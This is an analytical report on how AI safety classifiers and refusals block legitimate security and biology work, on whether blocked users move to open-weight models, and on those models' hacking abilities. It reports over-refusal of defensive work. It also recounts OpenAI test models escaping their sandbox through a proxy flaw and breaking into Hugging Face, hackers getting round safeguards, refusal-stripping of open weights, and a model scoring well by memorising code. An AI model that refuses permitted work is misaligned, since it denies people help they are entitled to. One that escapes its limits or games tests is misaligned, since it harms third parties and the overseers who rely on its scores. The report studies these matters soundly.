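The models most often refused some of the most useful tasks. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (changing a computer's settings to make it harder to attack), 34.3% about analysing malicious software and 18.9% about responding to an incident, but none about analysing logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests.

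The models' refusals depended on more than forbidden words, however. Campbell and colleagues trained a program to predict refusals from a numerical representation of each request's meaning, and it did much better than one that used only alarming words and claims of authorisation. The models seem to have learned to treat a whole area of meaning as dangerous, and defenders' requests fall within it because defenders need to understand attacks.

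Students got refusals on 21.8% of requests that claimed authorisation with a phrase such as "blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of other requests. The overall average implies that only about 6% of requests included such a phrase, so the higher rate is based on a fairly small group. Those students may also have been asking for riskier things.

To test this, the researchers removed the claims of authorisation from requests that the models had refused and kept the technical content. The refusal rate for this group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which suggests that the claim itself sometimes caused the refusal. But because they reworded only refused requests, the rate could not have risen, and some of the fall may have occurred because a model can answer the same question differently on a second try.

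A model might reasonably distrust a claim of authorisation, because anyone can type one and people who write jailbreaks often do. If attackers make the claim more often than defenders, it is evidence that the request is malicious, even though many honest users make it too. A model that sees only text cannot tell whether the claim is true, which is one reason for developers to vet users separately.

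Some of the study's refusal rates are probably too high. The researchers detected refusals by searching each answer for certain phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful answer about a suspicious file could contain one of these phrases, so the method seems especially likely to overcount refusals in malware analysis. In a check of 200 answers, the phrase search flagged 50% as refusals, while human readers counted 35%. Campbell and colleagues therefore describe their rates as upper bounds. Reducing all the rates by the same proportion would not correct them reliably, because the checked answers had a much higher share of apparent refusals than the full set.

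### Claude Fable 5 since June 2026

With the newest Claude models, most false positives come from separate classifiers rather than the model itself. In Anthropic's tests without classifiers, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of sensitive but benign requests with no added instructions, and 0.59% with the instructions used in its chat service. Tests like OR-Bench would miss most of the blocks that Fable 5's users experience if researchers ran them on the model alone.

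Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, offered to a small group of vetted organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models says the new classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work on building other advanced AI models. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user received a notice.

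Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. That figure includes blocks on dangerous requests, so it is not a false positive rate. But if malicious users are rare, most of the affected sessions must have belonged to legitimate users. Suppose the safeguards triggered in 4% of a million sessions, and 100 of the million were malicious. At least 39,900 of the 40,000 affected sessions would then be legitimate.

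The average also doesn't show large differences between users. If security specialists and biologists accounted for 4% of sessions and triggered a safeguard every time, while no one else ever did, the overall rate would be 4%. Something close to this happened in biology, where Anthropic intentionally launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked", according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). People who asked about their symptoms or a biology lesson could therefore get an answer from the weaker model instead.

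Anthropic chose a broad block because a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon, so it ruled out releasing the model without the block. Programmers, writers and other users outside biology got the model sooner, at the expense of biologists, who would have had to wait in either case.

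Cybersecurity specialists had similar complaints. An article on longform.social described one early tester whose requests went to Opus 4.8, and suggested that the classifiers might be detecting anything related to cybersecurity rather than separating benign from malicious work. One person's trial cannot establish how common this was, but the account is plausible because Anthropic described the margin as unusually wide. The classifier announced on 30 June then caused more false alarms in ordinary programming.

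Anthropic later explained its rules in more detail. According to IT Brief New Zealand, it classifies cybersecurity requests as prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use or benign, and responds differently to each category. Written categories let outsiders dispute where a task belongs, but the classifier still has to identify a request's category from its text.

The first large reduction came in biology. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier should block, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 could now answer many more questions about laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork, and give doctors and nurses more help with clinical tasks.

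Anthropic checked that the new classifier, which took about two months, still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research requests, but did not report how many it missed. If the check was sound, most of what was blocked at launch no longer needed to be blocked for safety once a better classifier existed. Like the improvement between the two versions of Qwen, this suggests that better judgement can reduce false positives without an equal loss of protection.

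The 85% reduction helped professional biologists much less. Fable 5 still handed over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Suppose 90 of every 100 biology requests concern health or education, ten concern research, and the classifier at first blocks them all. An 85% reduction leaves 15 blocks, which could include all ten research requests, in which case researchers would notice no difference.

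Anthropic improved its cybersecurity safeguards with Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports a 60% reduction in false positives. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) instead reports roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. The two measures differ because interventions include blocks that Anthropic intends. Axios also reports 85% fewer interventions in biology, but this figure probably refers to the August improvement, because Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's biology safeguards.

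Part of the improvement in cybersecurity may come from a rule change. Fable 5.1 lets any user search for flaws in source code, the form of a program that programmers write and read, but still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form that computers run. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code, while attackers often do not. The rule still blocks defenders who must examine a program without its source code, perhaps because the supplier won't share it.

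Anthropic measured false positives on defensive work by running its classifiers on a sample of cybersecurity sessions from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 that an AI model had identified as purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5, a less capable model that Anthropic also sells. The classifiers still caught every example in a separate test set of harmful requests. Real traffic is a better basis for measuring false positives than invented prompts, but the sample contains only what people asked the older models, and the AI model that picked out the defensive sessions may share some of the classifiers' mistakes.

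Blocks remained common for security work after these changes. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers Fable 5.1, tells people who do routine cybersecurity tasks to expect "high fallback rates". It also says that false positive rates in September were lowest for biology, copying attempts and the development of advanced AI models, which implies that they were higher in cybersecurity.

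Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says Fable still has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and directs organisations working in these fields to apply for access to Mythos. The percentages for earlier versions do not show how often Fable 5.2 or other companies' models block legitimate users. Those companies' classifiers and margins may be quite different.

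### What a blocked user loses

When a safeguard passes a blocked request to another model, the user loses the difference in ability between the two models, which varies greatly by task. Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, with Opus 5. On a test of finding flaws in open-source software, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%, so a user who only needed to find a flaw would have lost nothing. On a test of writing exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98.0% and Opus 5 in 52.4%, so a defender who needed a working exploit to prove that a flaw was serious would have been much worse off with Opus 5. Fable 5.1 sends blocked cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8, so the actual loss may be larger than in either comparison.

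Biologists may lose more, because Anthropic withholds Mythos 5's abilities in molecular biology and drug design from most of them. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus models about 80% of the time. Anthropic also estimates that the model made parts of the company's drug design work about ten times faster. Both figures are the developer's own assessments of its product.

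Companies that build their own software on Claude must set up the fallback to a weaker model themselves, and until they do, blocked requests go unanswered. The weaker model may also refuse. Anthropic notes that its checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger a block without typing anything suspicious. After a switch, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user changes it back, and the original request may then trigger the block again.

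Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model produces any output, including some biology requests. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, but legitimate users who trigger the biology classifier by mistake also pay it, and then pay separately for the weaker model's answer.

Delay matters most when an attack is under way. A student with a homework question can reword it and lose a minute, but Hugging Face's team needed its attacker's logs analysed during a live investigation. Campbell and colleagues argue that the problem is worse for AI agents, which carry out a series of steps without supervision. If an agent is refused, it may be unable to reword the request, and might leave a system unprotected while reporting that the job is done. The concern is reasonable, but they studied single requests from people and did not test agents.

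Nobody appears to have measured how much harm these blocks do. Campbell and colleagues describe a plan to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score but report no result. A count of fallbacks doesn't show whether a user was content with the weaker answer or abandoned a project. It also omits people who stopped asking because they expected a refusal. The tapering studies had a similar gap because they used insurance claims, which recorded overdoses but not pain.

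Some of this would be fairly easy to find out. Anthropic keeps the traffic of its most capable models for 30 days, partly to identify false positives. It could have independent experts review a random sample of blocks, then publish the share they considered mistaken. The experts could not always tell whether a request was honest, but they could estimate how many blocks stopped plainly harmless work. To learn how those blocks affected users, someone would have to contact them and ask what they did next.

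## Do users who are turned away move to less restricted AI models?

Some users do. Hugging Face was turned away while investigating its July 2026 break-in and moved to a less restricted model, and several security professionals describe similar choices. But nobody appears to have measured how often refusals cause users to switch, and people also choose open-weight models because the models are cheap, private and increasingly capable.

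Instead of moving to a less restricted model, a blocked user can reword the request, accept a weaker model's answer, apply for trusted access or give up. An attacker can also try a jailbreak. Many people use more than one model, so someone may keep a hosted model for most work and use an open-weight one only for tasks the hosted model refuses.

To measure the effect of refusals, researchers would need to know what blocked users would have done without them. Suppose 200 of 1,000 blocked users run an open-weight model within a month, and 150 of 1,000 similar users who were never blocked do the same. Refusals then caused about 50 of the 200 switches, which is 5% of blocked users rather than 20%. Almost all the evidence on AI lacks a comparison group like this.

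### The break-in at Hugging Face

The intruder at Hugging Face turned out to be a group of OpenAI's own models, whose hacking ability OpenAI was testing with a benchmark called ExploitGym. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the benchmark has 898 problems, in each of which a model is given a known software flaw and must write working attack code. OpenAI (2026) says it had reduced the models' refusals and left out the classifiers that normally block such work so that it could measure their full ability.

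The test environment let the models download software packages only through a proxy server. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy, used it to reach the internet, and inferred that Hugging Face might store the benchmark's solutions. They took over a public code-testing system to use as a base, then gave Hugging Face a malicious dataset that ran commands on its servers. They then collected credentials and moved into internal systems. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the models opened was five datasets that seem to be related to hacking benchmarks.

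Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. To find out what the intruder had done, the security team needed to give an AI model large volumes of real attack commands and code. The team first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face did not name these models in its disclosure, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Claude Fable.

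The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own servers. They used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, identify which credentials the intruder had touched, separate real damage from decoys and decipher most of the intruder's encrypted commands. Hugging Face says this took hours, when such work would usually take days. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the company also used GLM-5.2 to detect the attack, but Hugging Face credits the model only with the analysis.

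The team started with hosted models and left them only after the blocks, which is good evidence that the refusals caused this switch. But running GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines also meant that none of the stolen credentials in the logs went to an outside provider. A team that considered this from the start might choose a local model even if hosted models never refused. Hugging Face gives both reasons when it advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own systems before an attack.

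The incident provides much less evidence about attackers. When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it did not know which model had attacked it, and suggested either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had lowered the safeguards itself, and nobody had jailbroken the models or turned to an open-weight model to avoid a refusal.

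Hugging Face wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was passing its feedback to the providers. Others drew stronger conclusions. Forlini quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, as saying that the safeguards had "actually impaired defensive security" and that limits on American models were making the country less competitive. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told her that a company can't have its tools refusing to examine malicious code during an attack. He has a commercial interest in that argument because his business is built around open models. OpenAI, which has no such interest, confirms that Hugging Face was already using open models to reconstruct the attack when the two companies made contact.

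OpenAI then added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, but vetting is much less useful after an attack has begun. If Hugging Face had joined before July, its team might have been able to analyse the logs with a hosted model.

### Other security teams

In October 2026 attackers broke into an older system belonging to OpenCode, which makes an open-source coding agent. Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026), summarising TechCrunch's reporting, explains that some customers stored API keys in the company's online console. These keys are passwords that let a program use a paid AI service. Developers reported unauthorised charges, some of more than $1,000. Syzov's Ukrainian article *Hackers Broke Into the AI Coding Tool OpenCode* (2026) adds that the company's struggle to respond showed that companies without vetted access to less restricted models increasingly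 find it hard to defend themselves against large attacks that use AI.

OpenCode's case is weaker evidence of switching than Hugging Face's, because Syzov's article doesn't name a model that refused or describe a replacement. The case seems closer to undertreatment harm.

The attack may involve another kind of substitution, in which people replace legal access to models with stolen access to the same models. OpenCode linked the attack to distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train another model. Bot Mutiny notes that leaked keys can help people do this in countries where access to American models is restricted. Sceptics replied that the incident was an ordinary breach and that nobody had shown the thieves used the keys for distillation.

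Interviews with security professionals give more direct accounts of switching. InternetUA's *AI Increasingly Refuses to Help With Cybersecurity* (2026), also in Ukrainian, reports that some teams move to open-weight models after repeated refusals. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, believes providers' policies push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models, especially the GLM family. Specialists can download these models and run them on their own networks without anyone's approval.

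Paolo Stagno, the chief technology officer of Crowdfense, gave a different reason. His colleagues use leading hosted models mainly for reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but search for flaws and write exploits on local systems so that the material never leaves the company's control. An unknown flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and if it leaks, criminals can use it before a fix exists. Crowdfense would therefore have good reason to keep this work on its own machines even if hosted models never refused it. Its use of local systems is probably not a case of switching caused by refusals.

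The same article reports that vetted users still get inconsistent results. A model may answer a request in full one day and refuse it another. Trusted access should reduce switching, but if it is unreliable, even approved users have a reason to keep another model available.

Some people dislike the vetting itself. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product they were responsible for. It found a problem with a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. The engineer objected to the conditions for an exemption, which included several days' wait, proof of identity and less control over how long Anthropic kept the company's data. An older Claude model remained available, but the engineer complained that it also resisted security work. The engineer points out that criminals can use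 open-weight models with the safeguards removed, but gives no evidence of how many do.

Security organisations now advise defenders to prepare for refusals. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, recommends that teams track how often models refuse their requests and plan accordingly. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives similar advice about the tools used to investigate attacks. If companies follow this advice, some will install an open-weight model before any hosted model has refused them. A count of users who switch after a block would miss these companies, even though refusals of other users' requests influenced their decision.

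These accounts establish that some defenders switch, but not how many. Journalists writing about refusals look for people who have had trouble with them, so they are unlikely to report on someone who reworded a question and got an answer on the second attempt.

Many attackers apparently don't need to switch models. Researchers at Cisco Talos studied chat logs and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally exposed online. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers used mostly closed models and easily got around the safeguards. The sample may exaggerate hackers' reliance on closed models, because much of it came from computers running hosted tools such as Claude Code and Codex. Still, a refusal may stop an honest user who accepts it but not a dishonest user who keeps trying until the same model helps.

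### What users prefer when a model refuses

The largest study of how people react to refusals, *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025), uses data from Chatbot Arena, a website now called LMArena. Visitors type a request, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single request. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a program that labelled the rest. The program agreed with his labels on 88% of answers it had not seen before.

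Pasch separated refusals on ethical grounds, such as safety or legality, from refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to live data. He treated answers that gave a warning but still attempted the task as a separate category.

| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical warning, then an attempt | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
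| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Many ethical refusals ended in ties, probably because both models refused. An ethical refusal won only 4% of the time against a normal answer. When Pasch adjusted for the competing models and the length and relevance of their answers, an ethical refusal still reduced the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points.

People objected less when a refusal seemed justified. Pasch ran the refused requests through OpenAI's automatic moderation tool, which flagged 30% of them as potentially harmful. Refusals won 11% of comparisons on flagged requests and 7% on the others, many of which were about minor matters such as jokes or cheating in video games. Longer refusals also did better, perhaps because they offered reasons or alternatives.

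The warnings in the second row won slightly more often than normal answers overall, perhaps partly because some of them competed against outright refusals. Against normal answers they won 27% of the time, still far better than 4%. A partial answer may therefore give users less reason to leave than a flat refusal. This suggests that a fallback could reduce switching, though Pasch did not study fallbacks, and a weak answer from another model could also annoy people.

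None of these votes shows that anyone changed models. A voter already has both answers on the screen, so choosing the more helpful one takes no extra effort, while moving real work to another model may require a new account, new software or expensive hardware. Only 2.7% of the answers in the study were ethical refusals, so even a customer who hates refusals might prefer a model that does better on everything else. Chatbot Arena's visitors also choose to be there, and may be more interested than most people in testing a model's limits.

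Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used data from the same website to study how refusals affect competition between language models. They built a discrete choice model, which statistically describes how people choose among options with different qualities. It covers whether users make risky requests and which language model they think answers best, given that some may refuse.

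Hypothetical numbers show why refusals can matter so much in such a model. Let *q* be the quality of a model's answers and *r* the share of requests it refuses. If a refusal is worth nothing, the average value of asking is:

value = *q* × (1 − *r*)

Suppose a proprietary model has a quality of 10 and an open-weight model has a quality of 8. If neither refuses ordinary requests, users prefer the proprietary model for those. If the proprietary model refuses 40% of risky requests and the open-weight model refuses 5%, their values for risky requests (quality times the share answered) are 6 and 7.6, so users prefer the open-weight model for those. If a rule made both refuse 40%, the values would be 6 and 4.8, and users would prefer the proprietary model for risky requests too.

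Kireyev and Vitorino estimated that proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares overall, but refused more often, which let weaker open models compete effectively for risky requests. A rule requiring the same moderation on every model could shift the market back towards proprietary ones. It would be hard to enforce on open-weight models, since users can alter their own copies.

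This is the best quantitative evidence that refusals give less restricted models an advantage, but it concerns preferences on a free website where visitors don't have to install anything. Its "market share" is estimated from votes, not customer counts. The category of risky requests also combines those from legitimate and malicious users, so the result does not show whether the people drawn to open models are mainly frustrated professionals or people the safeguards were right to stop.

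### Nearly three weeks without Fable 5

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 might seem a better test, because it took a model away from everyone at once. On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

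Economists call such an event a natural experiment because an outside decision changes people's circumstances much as an experiment would. Fable's users did not lose access because of anything they had asked, which removes one source of bias. That bias can arise when a classifier blocks people, because they may already do the kind of work that suits an open-weight model.

The timing of GLM-5.2's release confounds the test. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reports that Z.ai began releasing the model on 13 June, the day after the suspension. Within a week, it led the rankings of openly available models, and on 22 June Z.ai's shares rose by as much as 42% in a day. Someone who tried GLM-5.2 that week might have been replacing Fable 5 or might have been curious about a widely discussed new model.

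Its price was another attraction. Developers pay for hosted models by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word:

| Model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5 | $25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 |

On a test of long office projects, Fable 5 cost an average of $31 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $2.40. Fable 5 scored higher, but a company with thousands of routine tasks might well have preferred the cheaper model even if Fable 5 had stayed online. The security news site teiss says the use of Chinese open models is growing in Silicon Valley because they are nearly as capable as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and cost less.

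Rankings and share prices are also poor measures of switching. Rankings of answers don't measure how many people use each model, and removing the strongest competitor moves every other model up a place. Investors may have bought Z.ai's shares because they thought GLM-5.2 was good, regardless of what happened to Fable. No one appears to have published figures on what Fable's users did while it was offline.

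Detailed usage records could help, but only to a limited extent. A researcher could compare heavy users of Fable 5 with people who had hardly used it, much as Alpert and colleagues compared states with more and less OxyContin misuse. If the suspension caused switching, the heavy users should have taken up GLM-5.2 more often, and some should have returned to Fable 5 after 1 July. However, Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so its heavy users were early adopters, who would probably have been quick to try GLM-5.2 anyway. Three days was also too short for most companies to become dependent on the model.

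The controls covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Fable's users could also have switched to Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which scored higher than GLM-5.2 on the test of office projects. A customer who wanted the best available replacement for that kind of work could have stayed with Anthropic.

Even a clean result would not have measured the effect of refusals, because the suspension took away the whole model, including from people who used it to write letters or plan lessons, whereas a safety classifier blocks particular requests. The suspension may also have led customers to doubt that American models would stay available. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". A company that moved to GLM-5.2 for this reason was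 guarding against future government orders rather than reacting to a refused request.

Anthropic's August change to its biology classifier might be a better test. It cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, while the model stayed the same. If refusals drive people to other models, users with many health and biology questions should have reduced their use of open-weight models afterwards, relative to security specialists, for whom the safeguards did not change until September. Anthropic could see these customers return but not which other models they had used. Services that offer many companies' models through a single account could see both.

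Not everyone who wants to switch can run a large open-weight model. GLM-5.2 has about 744 billion parameters and needs a cluster of specialised chips or a very powerful workstation. Tom's Hardware considers Z.ai's own hosted service the most practical way to use it. Hugging Face had the servers and staff to run it privately, but a small company in the same position might have to send its attacker's logs, including any stolen passwords, to another provider or do without a model.

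### Age checks on pornography sites

Laws on pornography sites provide evidence from another online service, with the comparison group that the AI cases lack. Since 2023, many American states have required these sites to verify that visitors are adults, often with an identity document. Some large sites complied or blocked visitors from those states, while others ignored the laws, so a user who did not want to show identification could easily find a site that didn't require it.

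*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025) used Google search data to compare states with and without age-verification laws. For each state that passed a law, the researchers combined several states without one into a "synthetic control" whose earlier searches had followed a similar path. The difference between the state and its synthetic control after the law took effect is an estimate of what the law changed. The researchers published their analysis plan in advance, which limited their freedom to pick whichever method gave the most striking result.

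Three months after the laws took effect, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51%. Searches for the largest site that did not comply had risen by 48.1%, and searches for virtual private networks (VPNs) had risen by 23.6%. A VPN can make a visitor appear to be in a state where the site that complied requires no identification.

The two sites had different numbers of searches before the law, so these percentages don't mean that nearly everyone who left the first site went to the second. If the first site had started with 100 searches and the second with 40, the first would have lost 51 and the second would have gained about 19, or about 37% of the loss. Some of the other users may have used a VPN, gone to smaller sites or stopped looking. Searches are also an imperfect measure of visits, because people who know a site's address can go straight to it.

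Moving to a site that ignores the law resembles moving to a less restricted AI model. Using a VPN is closer to a jailbreak, because the user gets around the restriction and keeps the original product. A study that counted only people who switched sites would underestimate how many evade the rule, and one that also counted VPN users would overestimate substitution.

Search data also can't separate adults who object to showing identification from the children the laws are meant to stop. These adults resemble legitimate AI users who dislike vetting, such as the engineer who refused to hand over a passport. The age-check laws may therefore be a better guide to what happens when a developer demands identification than when a classifier blocks an occasional request.

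Switching was also unusually easy because the alternative sites were free, offered much the same material and took seconds to reach. An open-weight model may be less capable than a restricted one, and a large one is expensive to run. Most AI users also encounter refusals only occasionally, while the age laws affected every visit to a site that complied. These differences suggest that a smaller share of blocked AI users would switch, although that could change as open-weight models improve and become easier to run. The study supports the claim that restricting only some suppliers sends part of the demand to the others, but its percentages shouldn't be used as estimates for AI.

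## Are the models they move to more dangerous?

Someone who switches from a hosted model to an open-weight one usually gets a somewhat less capable model that refuses less often, and its developer cannot see how they use it. The danger depends mainly on who is switching. Fentanyl endangers the person who takes it, but an unrestricted AI model mostly endangers other people, and only if its user means harm or loses control of it.

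### How far behind are open-weight models?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models' hacking ability since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in. On 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as hosted models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it matched a hosted model released almost seven months earlier. The open-weight models AISI tested in 2025 were six to ten months behind.

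A gap in months measures how long ago hosted models reached the same level, but not how much they have improved since. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 about four months behind in cybersecurity. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that it scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write attack code for 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, two months older, scored 57.2%.

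The two institutes then tested Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model never gained full control of the target program for any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best hosted models did so for 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, though, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

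Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. It started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and changed only the later stages of training. Z.ai gives these scores on the model's download page, *GLM-5.3*:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5/Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 78.1% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
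| ExploitBench (writing attack code) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 40.0% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (problems solved, up to six hours each) | 39 | 130 | 120 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 is as good as the best hosted models at finding known flaws. Its small lead on CyberGym could easily be due to chance, even with 1,507 tasks. It is well behind them at turning a flaw into a working attack, but its ability to do so more than doubled in about two months. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's Japanese article *China's Open AI "GLM-5.3" Has More Than Twice Its Predecessor's Attack-Code Ability* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute also found it more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at writing attack code.

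When Fable 5 blocks a request, the user is left with the fallback, Opus 4.8, so that is the more relevant model to compare with GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 scored higher than Opus 4.8 on all three tests. A defender or an attacker who needs a working exploit could therefore do better with GLM-5.3, which is free, than with the fallback.

Other tests disagree on the size of the remaining gap. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. The security company Irregular found a much larger difference on long attacks with many dependent steps. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 such scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, similar test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology,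 CAISI's parent agency, puts GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts it further back.

Some scores may overstate how well a model would do on unfamiliar software. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model's memory of the original code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original code can spot a change without understanding why it is dangerous. Hosted models do this too, so their scores are also affected.

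On easier tasks, weaker models may perform as well as Fable 5. When Anthropic checked the Amazon report on Fable 5's safeguards, it found that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, matched Fable 5. An attacker whose request Fable 5 blocks can therefore download a model that does the same work.

There is much less evidence about biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 correctly answered 91.4% of a set of graduate-level science questions, close to Mythos Preview's 92.9%. But making a biological weapon also takes laboratory skills that written questions do not test. Anthropic broadly blocked biology in response to the abilities of Fable 5, a stronger model than any in these comparisons.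 None of the scores that Z.ai published for GLM-5.3 is specific to biology. Restrictions on hosted models may therefore still keep some dangerous biological help out of reach, but they keep back much less help with ordinary hacking.

### How often do open-weight models refuse?

In *The Safety Divide*, the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested 17 open models with ten prompts, each repeated ten times. The models gave harmful answers 44% of the time when asked for the addresses of synagogues in an Ohio city and the nearest gun shops, and 68% of the time when asked about silencers and untraceable homemade guns.

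In the study, neither open nor hosted models were consistently safer. OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o gave no harmful answers, but its newer GPT-5 gave them 26% of the time, compared with 5% for the open-weight Llama-3.1. ADL suggests that GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o partly because OpenAI designed it to give a safe partial answer where GPT-4o would have refused. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b got a nearly perfect safety score because it refused almost everything. ADL left it out of most results because that score was misleading.

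ADL's percentages are also rough, and ADL calls the study exploratory. The researchers searched for harmful answers using words such as "weapon" and "bomb", which could appear in a harmless explanation of gun law, although people also reviewed the answers. Many of the models were small, and most of the addresses they gave were wrong.

CAISI's tests give better evidence about current models. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a criminal purpose, even when CAISI tried publicly known jailbreaks. It refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for attack code without stating a criminal purpose. GLM-5.3 also attempted all 13 of Irregular's attack scenarios, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

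Whether this is a fault depends on who is asking, since defenders need help with attack code too. These models seem to judge a request largely by its stated purpose, which avoids many false positives but does little to stop attackers who don't reveal their purpose.

In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models that CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so a detailed wrong answer would count as a failure of the safeguards even if it was useless to an attacker.

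CAISI treats all these results as a minimum, because people who have a model's weights can remove its refusals altogether. This once took an expert, but free tools have made it much easier. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. These are published versions, not users, and many may be near copies that hardly anyone runs. But anyone can download them, so one good version is enough to make a model without refusals widely available.

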